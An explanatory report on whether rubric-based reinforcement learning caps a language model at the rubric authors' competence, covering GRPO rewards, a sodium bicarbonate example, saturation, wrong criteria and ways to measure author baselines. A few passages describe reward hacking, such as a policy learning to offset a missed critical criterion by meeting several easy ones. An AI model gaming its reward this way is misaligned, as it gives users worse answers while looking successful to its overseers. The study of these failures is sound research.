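# How to test whether training on expert rubrics caps a model at the authors' competence

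## How rubric training works and why it might have a ceiling

Rubric training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model answers a question, a second model checks the answer against a written list of criteria, and the weighted share of criteria it meets becomes the reward. Developers use it for subjects such as medicine, law and scientific explanation, where a computer program cannot simply mark an answer right or wrong. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), and the closest comparison is an examiner's marking scheme.

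In this report, the *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a *criterion* is a single item on the list, which an answer either meets or fails. The *author* is the person or model that wrote the rubric. The *grader* is the model that checks each of the policy's answers against the criteria during training. Many papers call it a judge or a verifier.

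Rubric training might have a ceiling because an answer that already meets every criterion can't score higher by being better, just as a pupil who knows more than the person who wrote the marking scheme can't earn more than full marks. If the criteria together describe the answer the rubric's author would have given, a policy trained to maximize the reward will move towards that answer and stop there. If they list only conditions that every good answer has to meet, the policy can satisfy them all and still do better than the author on anything the criteria don't cover.

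### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a set-up that later work still follows in outline. Their policy is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each question it produces sixteen answers, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then compares each answer with the rubric for that question. In the version with explicit weights it judges every criterion separately and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward for an answer $\hat y$ to a question $x$ is

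$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the grader's 1 or 0. With positive weights the reward runs from 0, when the answer meets nothing on the list, to 1, when it meets everything.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried an implicit version, in which the grader uses the whole rubric to give the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10. The grader's own judgment can affect that mark, so an answer might still get credit for a point that no criterion covers. The explicit version is therefore better for isolating the effect of the rubric author's criteria.

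The rewards then have to change the policy. Most rubric studies do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average over the sampled group instead. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

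$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The update makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the words of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of itself. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 such steps.

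Two details of this procedure matter for the ceiling. First, the policy never reads the rubric or the author's answer. It learns only which of its own attempts scored better, so it isn't copying an expert's text. Second, every word in an answer receives the same advantage, so a correct remark that no criterion covers becomes more probable if the rest of the answer scored well and less probable if the rest scored badly.

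Implementations of this basic method vary. The grader in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) judges one criterion at a time, giving a yes or no with a short justification, while *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows half credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts an offset from the weighted sum before dividing. *CoCA* (2026) keeps the yes-or-no checklist and GRPO but drops the division by the standard deviation. It also describes a variant that uses the criteria to supervise individual words, which leaves the policy less clearly separated from the rubric.

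The standard deviation measures how much the sampled answers' marks vary. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that it is zero when all the answers get the same mark. A group in which every answer meets every criterion (saturation) therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from.

### The sodium bicarbonate question

RaR-Medicine, the medical data set that Gunjal and colleagues released, contains 20,166 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has metabolic acidosis (blood that is too acidic). His pH is 7.05, his PCO2 is 15 mmHg, his bicarbonate is 5 mEq/L and his base deficit is given as −40 mEq/L.

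The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. It advises against giving all of that at once, because rapid correction can do harm, and recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

The rubric has seven criteria, with printed weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and −1. For training with explicit weights, Gunjal and colleagues replaced numbers like these with one value per category: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They also worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. With these values, the maximum score on this rubric is 5.3 points.

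Here are two invented answers. Answer A follows the reference closely. It restates the patient's figures, calculates 780 mEq, warns against full correction and recommends 150 mEq over four hours. Answer B makes the same calculation, gives the same warning and adds that the base deficit points to severe acidosis. But it recommends 100 mEq over the first two hours, followed by a new blood test to determine the next dose.

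| Criterion, in short | Category | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
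| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Does not omit the risks of giving the full amount | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Reward | | | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Any sound answer should explain why the first correction is partial, whatever dose it recommends. The criterion about 150 mEq, which has the highest weight, instead requires one clinician's figure for full marks. Giving 100 mEq and repeating the blood test may or may not be better for this man, but the reward is the same either way because no criterion covers repeat testing.

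The effect on the policy depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose that early in training the other fourteen of the sixteen sampled answers calculate 780 mEq and recommend giving all of it. A strict grader might give them credit for the formula and the patient's data, for a reward of 0.32 each. The group mean is then 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.19, so Answer A has an advantage of 2.98 and Answer B has one of 2.27. GRPO reinforces both. Now suppose that training has gone well, and fifteen of the sixteen answers look like Answer A. Answer B still earns 0.81, but its advantage is −3.87, so the update pushes the policy away from it. Without the division by the standard deviation, its advantage is −0.12, and the push is in the same direction but much weaker.

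The question's figures are also inconsistent. The usual formula for base excess is 0.93 × (bicarbonate − 24.4 + 14.8 × (pH − 7.4)), which for this patient gives a deficit of about 23 mEq/L, well short of the 40 given in the question. With 23, the dosing formula gives about 450 mEq, but the reference answer uses 40 and gets 780. A policy that noticed the mismatch would earn nothing for saying so, and if it corrected the number in its calculation, it would fail the criterion that requires 780 mEq, so on this point at least it could lose marks for knowing more than the author.

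This shows that a single rubric can mix requirements that any good answer must meet with details of one particular answer, so the ceiling is unlikely to be all or nothing. It doesn't prove that such criteria are common, or that they shape what a policy learns over thousands of questions.

### Who writes the rubrics

Specialists write some rubrics. The best-known collection is HealthBench, a test of medical conversation. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues regard human expertise as the best source of rubrics but too expensive for routine use.

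Expert rubrics are nevertheless a large business. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, covers Mercor, a company that manages tens of thousands of experts for AI developers. The experts write rubrics after consulting a team of others in their field. On its *Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience)* page, which recruits management consultants, Mercor promises that "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." This is advertising, but it describes fairly well what a ceiling would consist of.

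Expert rubrics can still be hard for the strongest models. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested frontier models on 75 prompts with expert criteria, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on only 40.4% of the tasks. A model trained on tasks like these can improve a lot before any limit in the rubric authors' knowledge could hold it back.

Many training sets instead use a model to turn an expert's answer into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o for the medical questions and o3-mini for the scientific ones, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question. Their instructions described the reference answer as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive" and told the model to use it only as guidance. The 150 mEq criterion suggests that these instructions do not reliably keep the reference answer's specific details out of the rubric.

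The model can also write criteria that go well beyond the reference answer. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the one-sentence reference answer is that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, about polarity, solubility constants and more. One of them requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. o3-mini copied that word, presumably a garbled "emulsifiers", from the question into a criterion with a weight of 4 out of 5. This rubric is limited by the model that wrote it at least as much as by the expert behind the reference answer.

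Other developers leave out the expert's answer. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a model only the user's question and tells it to break the question down into criteria that a grader can judge one at a time, without answering it. Any knowledge in the rubric must therefore come from the question or the model.

Model-written rubrics need an outside check, and *Rubricon* (2026) shows one way to provide it. Its experiment trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on rubrics from two generators, using 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then scored the resulting models on 500 other prompts against physicians' criteria. This can show whether a model's rubric is a good substitute for a physician's, but not whether the trained policy has any knowledge the physicians lacked, because the physicians' criteria are again the measure.

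Chen and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which a model drafts the rubric, experts revise it once, and model graders then apply it at scale. So "the author" may be one physician, a panel that has pooled its knowledge, a language model, or a language model working from somebody else's answer. Anyone who claims that training caps a policy at the author's competence has to specify whose competence they mean.

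### Preference training and outcome training

Rubrics are a recent addition to two older ways of producing a reward, which Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes in more detail.

In preference training, people or models compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many of these choices and use it to score the policy's answers. Unlike a rubric's author, evaluators don't have to state in advance what a good answer contains, so they can favour an answer for a point they would never have thought to write down.

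Outcome training rewards a model when its result passes an automatic check, such as an answer that matches a known one or a program that passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards for accuracy and correct format alone. Gunjal and colleagues treat outcome training as using a rubric with a single criterion. That criterion concerns only the result, while a longer rubric may also prescribe the reasoning that leads to it.

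### The open question

A policy can score higher on a rubric without learning anything about the subject. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria. On the 81 prompts set aside for validation, the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. Criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, while some on content and facts stayed unmet. This is only weak evidence, because the run was short and the sorting of criteria by keyword was exploratory. But it is consistent with how GRPO works. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, and the policy is more likely to produce a better layout than a missing fact.

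The same mechanics also give a reason to doubt the ceiling. A language model starts with knowledge from far more text than any one author has read, and some of it will turn up in the sampled answers. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who writes rubrics for Mercor, told Gold that the model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of herself. At other times she finds its answers misleading or alarmist and corrects them. During training she is not there to tell these apart, and the grader has only the criteria she wrote before the answer existed. It is unclear whether a policy that is rewarded only for what the author wrote down can become better than the author.

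## What each reading of a rubric predicts

Whether rubric training has a ceiling depends on whether any answer that meets every criterion on the rubric is better than the answer the rubric's author would have given.

Under the *target reading*, every answer that earns full marks resembles the rubric author's own answer, and none is better. Under the *necessary-condition reading*, every good answer earns full marks, including answers better than the author's, because the criteria cover only what any good answer must have. "Better" means better by some standard other than the rubric, such as the judgment of an expert who knows more than the author.

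The same distinction applies to individual criteria. A criterion fits the target reading if an answer that a stronger expert prefers could fail it. The requirement for about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate probably fits this reading, but the requirement to explain why the first correction is partial does not.

Some rubrics are designed as targets for a model to match. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds rubrics from the answers of several teacher models so that a student model learns to answer as they do. One candidate criterion was "Uses proof by induction", but only two of the four teachers had used induction, while the other two had computed the result directly. Under this criterion, a student that computed the result directly would lose marks even though its answer was equally correct. The method flags such splits to keep the student from copying one teacher's style,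 so even with a rubric designed as a target, the developers wanted to allow a wider range of answers than any single teacher's answer would suggest.

Rubrics written for ordinary grading can also work mainly through the author's answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) removed everything from its rubrics except the official answer and had models grade the same work again. On the five questions that separated the writers clearly, the spread of marks between writers was a median of 114% of the spread under the full rubric. The graders' consistency was almost unchanged, at 0.888 against 0.880 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the other criteria added very little. This fits the target reading, but a narrow set of answers caps the model only if better answers exist outside it. When a question has one right answer and the author knows it, a policy loses nothing by converging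 on the author's answer.

Most criteria leave room for additions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that most of the weight fell on those that reward an answer for containing something. An answer that contains everything the rubric's author asked for can also include an insight the author lacks, or extra mistakes, and still get full marks.

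### How training moves a policy into the set

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which proposes a way to compare rubrics, gives a simple model of what training does. It treats the trained policy as the one that stays closest to the initial policy while giving full-mark answers often enough. Training then changes how often the policy gets full marks, but the mix of answers among those with full marks stays as it was, and so does the mix among the rest. If the chance of a full-mark answer rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, average quality changes by

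$$\Delta Q=(p_1-p_0)\,(Q_{\text{full}}-Q_{\text{rest}})$$

where $Q_{\text{full}}$ is the average quality of the initial policy's full-mark answers and $Q_{\text{rest}}$ is the average quality of its other answers.

The same arithmetic works for any feature of an answer, including an insight that the author lacks. The two averages become the share of full-mark answers that contain the insight and the share of other answers that do. In each of the three invented cases below, training raises the chance of full marks from 20% to 90%.

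| Share of full-mark answers with the insight | Share of other answers with it | Share of all answers before training | Share of all answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 9% | 23% |

In the top row, the criteria exclude the insight, as the target reading implies, and training almost removes it. The other two rows fit the necessary-condition reading, because answers with the insight can get full marks. If the insight is unrelated to the criteria, training leaves it as common as before. If answers that meet the criteria also tend to contain the insight, perhaps because both come from careful reasoning about the patient, training makes it more common, even though no criterion mentions it.

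GRPO doesn't match this model exactly, because it rewards an answer that meets nine criteria out of ten almost as much as one that meets all ten. The mix of answers can therefore shift in ways the model leaves out. But the model does show that the effect on an insight depends on whether it is more common among full-mark answers or among the rest, which researchers can measure before training.

### Three meanings of "cap"

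The claim that rubrics cap a policy at their authors' competence can mean three things. Under the *strict cap*, the trained policy's answers are never better than the authors' own. Under the *no-gain cap*, training adds nothing on matters the authors don't know, though the policy keeps what it already knew. Under the *pull-down*, training makes the policy worse where it used to know more than the authors.

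Suppose the authors all get the same 100 questions wrong, and the policy gets 30 of them right before training. Under the strict cap, it gets none right after training. Under the no-gain cap, it still gets 30. A pull-down means it gets fewer than 30. If it gets 18, that is a pull-down, but the strict cap is false because the policy still beats the authors on 18 questions. If it gets 40, all three claims are false.

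The absence of a gain alone fits both readings. On the necessary-condition reading, the criteria don't cover the matters in question, so the reward doesn't train the policy to improve on them. On the target reading, a policy that moves towards the author's answer can't learn anything the author doesn't know. It may also keep its old knowledge for a while, if training stops early or the penalty for moving away from the reference copy limits the change. A policy that started out knowing nothing beyond what the authors know scores 0 both before and after training, whatever the rubrics are like.

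A policy may also be capable of more than its answers show. *RuACT* (2026) looked at criteria that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had failed to meet in all of eight answers. When the researchers sampled 64 more answers, the model met only 21% of these criteria at least once. But when they added the criterion to the prompt for 100 such cases, the success rate rose from 1.13% to 91.25%. *RuACT* takes this as a sign that the model could meet the criteria but rarely did so unasked. That's plausible for a criterion such as "mentions the side effects", but less so for one that states the missing fact, because the model can then copy the fact from the prompt.

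To separate the readings, an experiment has to test for a strict cap or a pull-down. It must start with a policy that already beats the authors on some questions and train it until it gets nearly full marks on the rubrics. If the target reading is right, most of the policy's lead over the authors should be gone by then. A strict cap implies a pull-down here, since a policy that starts ahead can only end up level with the authors by getting worse. If the lead is intact, the full-mark set must include answers better than the authors'.

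A fall in quality isn't enough to show a pull-down in this sense. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training made answers cover more of what the rubric listed, but their appropriateness, judged on physicians' criteria held out from training, fell below that of the untrained model. The main cause was the weighted sum, which let the policy learn to make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. In medicine and dialogue, changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, was enough to change the result. The policy got worse without getting closer to what the rubric's authors knew. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* addresses the same problem by making the reward depend first on the essential criteria, in effect treating them as necessary conditions. Grader error and over-optimisation can also make a policy worse in ways that look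 like a pull-down.

### When every answer gets full marks

Saturation is the simplest way for training to add nothing. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the policy gives eight answers that all score 10 out of 10. One of them also contains a correct insight that the rubric's author lacks. The group mean is 10, so every answer's reward minus the mean is 0. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation, which is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0, and GRPO makes the answer with the insight neither more nor less likely.

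Now suppose one of the ordinary answers misses a criterion and scores 9. Its advantage is −2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each. Training makes the insight a little more likely, but only because it was in an answer with full marks, and it reinforces everything in the six ordinary answers that scored 10 equally. If the answer with the insight scores 9 instead, perhaps because the insight took the space of a required remark, that answer gets the −2.65 and training discourages it.

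Training on a saturated rubric neither helps the policy surpass the rubric's author nor damages the policy's existing knowledge. This is another reason a lack of gain does little to distinguish the two readings.

Partial saturation is common. *RuACT* tracked 122,768 question-criterion pairs while training Qwen3-4B on the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues released. In 35.69% of the pairs every sampled answer met the criterion, and in another 25.19% none did. Neither kind affects the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes any mark that all the answers share. About three fifths of the criteria the rubric authors wrote therefore had no effect on training at any given time, and that share hardly changed during training.

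*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, POW3R, that takes account of this. It separates how much a criterion matters from how much the current policy can learn from it. The policy might learn nothing from an important criterion because every answer already meets it, but learn from a minor one on which the answers differ clearly. During training, POW3R moves weight towards the criteria on which the sampled answers currently differ. Tyagi and colleagues still use the weights that people assigned to define the goal and evaluate the result.

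POW3R did better than ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons across three starting models and two data sets, one of which includes images. It reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Later tests by other researchers found modest gains. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that its own method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of ordinary GRPO. *RuACT* reports that its own, similar reweighting method gained 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 with a smaller model.

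The level at which a model plateaus matters more for the ceiling than how fast it gets there. POW3R reweights the author's criteria during training but adds no new ones, so it can't reward an insight that none of them covers. It also can't distinguish between the eight perfect answers above, because a criterion that all of them meet adds the same amount to every reward, whatever its weight.

Getting past that point requires new criteria. *RuACT* has a model split a saturated criterion into finer ones and keeps those on which the current answers differ. In 71% of the saturated cases, the answers differed in how well they met the criterion, according to a separate model that graded them on a finer scale. With splitting and a second technique for criteria that no answer met, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.12% on four medical and scientific tests, against 56.52% for ordinary GRPO and 57.28% for reweighting.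 Splitting alone gave 57.34%, about the same as reweighting.

It is also unclear how far the splitting goes beyond the original author's knowledge. The model that proposes the finer criteria is given only the question and the criterion it is splitting. It can propose a criterion that requires a better explanation of a drug's risks, but little in that input would lead it to add a risk the rubric never mentioned. If it does add one, the ceiling is set by that model's knowledge instead of the author's.

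Chen and colleagues think the problem is built into fixed criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. Such criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones but do little to separate good answers from excellent ones. They describe this as a mathematical property that better rubric design can't remove. That seems right for any given list of criteria, though *RuACT* partly gets around it by changing the list during training.

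Some evidence suggests that rubrics agree more about what is bad than about what is better. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited answers to change their score on one rubric, then measured the change in their score on another. Answers edited to fail the experts' rubric also failed 40 to 65% of the criteria they had previously met on rubrics written by three models. Improvements carried over less well. Editing answers to meet every criterion on a model's rubric led to a significant gain on the experts' rubric for only one of the three models, Opus 5. The necessary-condition reading roughly predicts this, since different authors should agree on the minimum and differ on the rest. But an answer that already meets most of the experts' criteria has more room to fall than to rise, which might explain part of the difference.

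### Wrong criteria

The readings differ most over criteria that are wrong. If a rubric describes its author's answer, a policy trained on it should learn the author's mistakes along with everything else. But if a rubric lists what every good answer needs, a wrong criterion doesn't belong on it, and including one prevents correct answers from getting full marks.

The boric acid question is a small example. Its rubric rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers", a garbled word that o3-mini copied from the question. With the category values that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, this criterion is worth 0.7 of the 5.3 available points. An answer that earns all the other points but objects that immulcifiers don't exist gets a reward of 0.87, while one that makes up an explanation of what they do can get 1.

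Suppose seven of eight sampled answers accept the word and one objects to it. The objecting answer has an advantage of −2.65, the same as an answer that missed one criterion out of ten in the earlier example. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap between scores. So once a policy meets all the sound criteria on a rubric, a wrong criterion can affect training as strongly as an important one would, even if it is worth very few points. While answers still differ on several criteria, reweighting might make things worse, because it favours criteria on which the answers differ, and a policy that knows more than the author is likely to give answers that differ on the wrong criteria.

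In this case, the policy can answer that the question probably means emulsifiers and explain those, and a lenient grader would accept that. A policy that corrects the patient's base deficit has no similar way to satisfy the bicarbonate rubric.

A wrong criterion also matters more if the mistake recurs. One odd word among 20,625 science questions will have little effect on what a policy learns about chemistry. Such slips are compatible with the necessary-condition reading as a claim about rubrics in general, since most of the criteria could still be sound. A mistake that many authors share, such as an outdated dosing rule, would appear in many rubrics and push the policy in the same direction each time. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives a milder example of a recurring flaw. A rubric author who takes the request "improve my Spanish" at face value will reward lists of beginner's vocabulary,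 and many such rubrics would train a policy to ignore what users need. Its authors therefore read several model answers and restated the user's intent before writing any criteria. Reading other answers first might also widen the full-mark set, because it shows the rubric author good approaches they would not have taken.

A test of the target reading should therefore check whether the trained policy repeats, on new questions, mistakes that recur across the rubrics. Researchers can look for existing mistakes or plant their own. The test also needs a fair way to grade answers that disagree with the author. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade legal answers, recommends using the expert's marking sheet as a reference and not as the only right answer, so that graders first identify the kind of deviation. Without that step, graders would count an answer that corrects the author as a mistake.

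### The same dispute in education

Teachers had this argument long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes university teachers who judge one piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, and another mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes a teacher can name the quality that makes the difference but isn't allowed to count it, because it wasn't on the list given to students beforehand. Published lists for essays typically have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 from such lists without exhausting them.

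He proposes a demanding test for any set of criteria. It should be impossible to find outstanding work that falls short of excellence on any criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. The first condition holds only if the criteria are necessary for excellence, and it is the one that matters for a ceiling, because rubric training would discourage outstanding work that falls short on a criterion. Weak work that gets full marks shows only that the rubric is loose, which also leaves room for better answers.

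Sadler's evidence came from conversations with academics. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) reviewed 27 publications that criticise rubrics and concluded that, with a few exceptions, their evidence was "neither direct nor strong". Several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. One criticism was "criteria compliance", the idea that students do only what the stated criteria require. According to Campbell and Bokhove's summary in *Revitalising rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson found that research tends to show the opposite, with students using rubrics to understand what is expected, manage their own learning and do better work. They accept that some students will adapt strategically when a lot depends on the mark.

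A later review, *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect of rubrics on students' performance varies. In the successful cases, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, got feedback on it or assessed it themselves, and then revised it.

Little of this reassurance applies to a policy. A student reads the rubric, talks to a teacher and may care about the subject, whereas a policy in ordinary GRPO training receives a score without the rubric. Everything depends on that score, so the closest comparison is the exception that Panadero and Jonsson allow. Better marks also don't show whether a student can surpass the person who wrote the rubric. *SoK* raises the same doubt about law students, who may "learn the rubric, not the law", and leaves open whether their skill improves or only their scores.

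### Results that would favour one reading

The table lists possible results of an experiment and the reading, if any, each supports. The rows that favour a reading apply only when the answers are judged by experts stronger than the rubric's authors, and the researchers have ruled out grader error and over-optimisation.

| Result | Reading it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The policy beat the authors on some questions before training, but no longer does once it gets nearly full marks | Target | The strict cap holds in a case where it could have failed |
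| The policy's lead over the authors shrinks as its rubric score rises | Target | This is a pull-down |
| The policy repeats the authors' mistakes on new questions that it used to answer correctly | Target | It has learned what the authors believe, including what is false |
| The policy gets nearly full marks and keeps its lead over the authors | Necessary-condition | Answers better than the authors' can get full marks |
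| The policy answers more of the questions that the authors get wrong correctly than it did before training | Necessary-condition | Better answers became more common without a criterion that asked for them |
| The policy had no lead over the authors at the start and has none at the end | Neither | It had nothing to lose, and GRPO had nothing to reinforce |
| The policy gains nothing on matters the authors don't know, and is still far from full marks | Neither | Training may have stopped too early for a pull-down to appear |
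| Every sampled answer gets full marks from the start | Neither | All the advantages are zero |
| The rubric score rises, and the researchers measure nothing else | Neither | Both readings predict it |
| Answers also get worse on matters that the authors know well | Neither | A pull towards the authors' knowledge would not cause this |

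## Measuring what the authors know and finding questions beyond it

Testing whether training caps a policy at the rubric authors' competence requires measuring that competence. If a trained policy answers 70% of a set of medical questions correctly, that disproves the strict cap if the authors score 60%, but not if they score 80%. The *author baseline* is the measured quality of the authors' own answers to the same questions. A job title is a poor substitute because two cardiologists can differ a lot in what they know about a particular drug.

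*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualified them and how the developers recruited them. It also warns that small samples give noisy baselines. An author who gets 60% right in the long run will usually score between 46% and 74% on a test of 50 questions. With 200 questions the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, but a policy's five-point lead over the author could still be luck.

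### Four tests of an author

Researchers can test authors by asking them to answer from memory, answer with time and a search engine, improve the policy's answer, or choose the better of two finished answers. Authors usually appear to know more on each successive test.

In a *closed-book* test, people answer from memory. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave physicians 16 multiple-choice questions, which took about 20 to 30 minutes, and told them not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other sources. The physicians worked remotely, so the researchers couldn't check whether they followed this rule. Even if no one cheats, a closed-book score understates what authors can put into a rubric, because they can look things up while they write.

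An *open-book* test gives authors time and access to search. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at designing research experiments, paid each of its 24 experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the task. The experts used Opus 4.8 to write code but weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A similar rule would suit rubric authors. A physician could use a model to tidy up prose but not to suggest a diagnosis, because that would add to the physician's own medical knowledge.

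That rule is becoming harder to enforce. *New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians* (Optometry Times, 2026) cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians said they used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. If an author secretly asks a chatbot, the researchers will measure the chatbot's knowledge instead of the author's.

In an *editing* test, authors see the policy's answer and try to improve it. Similarly, the physicians in the multiple-choice study answered each question themselves, saw a model's answer, and then kept or changed their own. They had to answer first because nobody can give an unaided answer after seeing the model's. As the study's title indicates, the physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

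Researchers should count corrections and new mistakes separately. Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 75 are right after the rubric authors edit its answers. The authors might have fixed 12 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. The 12 corrections show that the authors know things the policy doesn't. The 7 new mistakes are more useful for testing for a cap, because an author who changes a correct answer to a wrong one might also write a criterion that penalises the correct one.

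In a *choosing* test, authors pick the better of two finished answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The two should be similar in length and style, or authors may choose the one that reads better. Guessing gives the right choice half the time, so the result needs a correction. If authors recognise the better answer on a share $k$ of the questions and guess on the rest, the share they get right is

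$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{2}$$

which means that $k=2p-1$. Authors who choose correctly 80% of the time recognise the better answer on about 60% of the questions.

The three cap claims need different baselines:

| Claim | Baseline it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cap | Open-book answers, or edited answers if the authors read model answers while writing their rubrics | The claim concerns the best answers the authors could give under the conditions in which they wrote |
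| No-gain cap | Choosing | Authors who recognise the right answer when they see it might have written a criterion for it, so a gain there isn't a gain beyond their knowledge |
| Pull-down | Choosing, plus the policy's own score before training | Authors who prefer the wrong answer are the ones most likely to write criteria that favour it |

The distinction in the first row matters when experts see model answers before their rubrics are written. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how physicians review example answers from the company's models, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures, and how this feedback becomes rubrics. A policy trained on such a rubric could beat the physician's own answers by making points that the physician took from a model's answer, even if it had learned nothing that the physician couldn't recognise.

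### Recognising a good answer and producing one

Authors may not always recognise more than they can produce. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were typically better at judging reasoning than at producing it, but its own experiment gave a less clear result. In the experiment, 195 people in the United States each solved three school-level maths problems and graded nine worked solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems. They correctly graded 83.1% of the correct solutions and 80.3% of the wrong ones, but only 74.5% of the solutions that combined a right answer with flawed reasoning.

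These percentages make grading look easier than it was. The researchers counted a grade as correct if it gave full marks to a flawless solution or less than full marks to a flawed one, so a coin toss would give a correct grade half the time, whereas guessing would solve a maths problem far less often. Grading took less time than solving, which is a practical reason to use a choosing test, but the experiment doesn't show that people know more when they judge than when they answer.

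The participants weren't experts and the problems were easy, so physicians or lawyers might show a larger advantage in judging. Researchers have to measure that advantage for their own rubric authors. A choosing test could also include solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because authors who can't tell these from sound solutions can't reliably write criteria that reward the sound ones. When the author is a model, it can be better at solving than at judging. Sun and colleagues found that frontier models solved nearly every problem but often passed flawed solutions with correct answers.

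### One author or a panel

Several people often revise a rubric together, and then any one author's knowledge is too low a baseline. Suppose each of five authors has a 60% chance of knowing a given fact, independently of the others. If the panel includes every point that any member can justify to the rest, the fact has a 99% chance of getting into the rubric. If at least three members must already know it, the chance is 68%, so the ceiling depends heavily on the panel's rule for including points. In practice, specialists share training and textbooks, so the gaps in their knowledge overlap and the panel gains less.

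The baseline is fairest when the panel answers the test questions by the same procedure it used to write the rubrics. If one person drafted the rubrics and four revised them, one should draft each answer and four should revise it. Averaging the scores of five people answering separately would instead measure how well they do on their own.

Taking the best of several attempts also raises the expert baseline. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. Under this rule, two experts who each independently succeed 60% of the time would reach 84%. This baseline is appropriate for a claim that a policy is better than the best available person, but the policy should get the same number of attempts.

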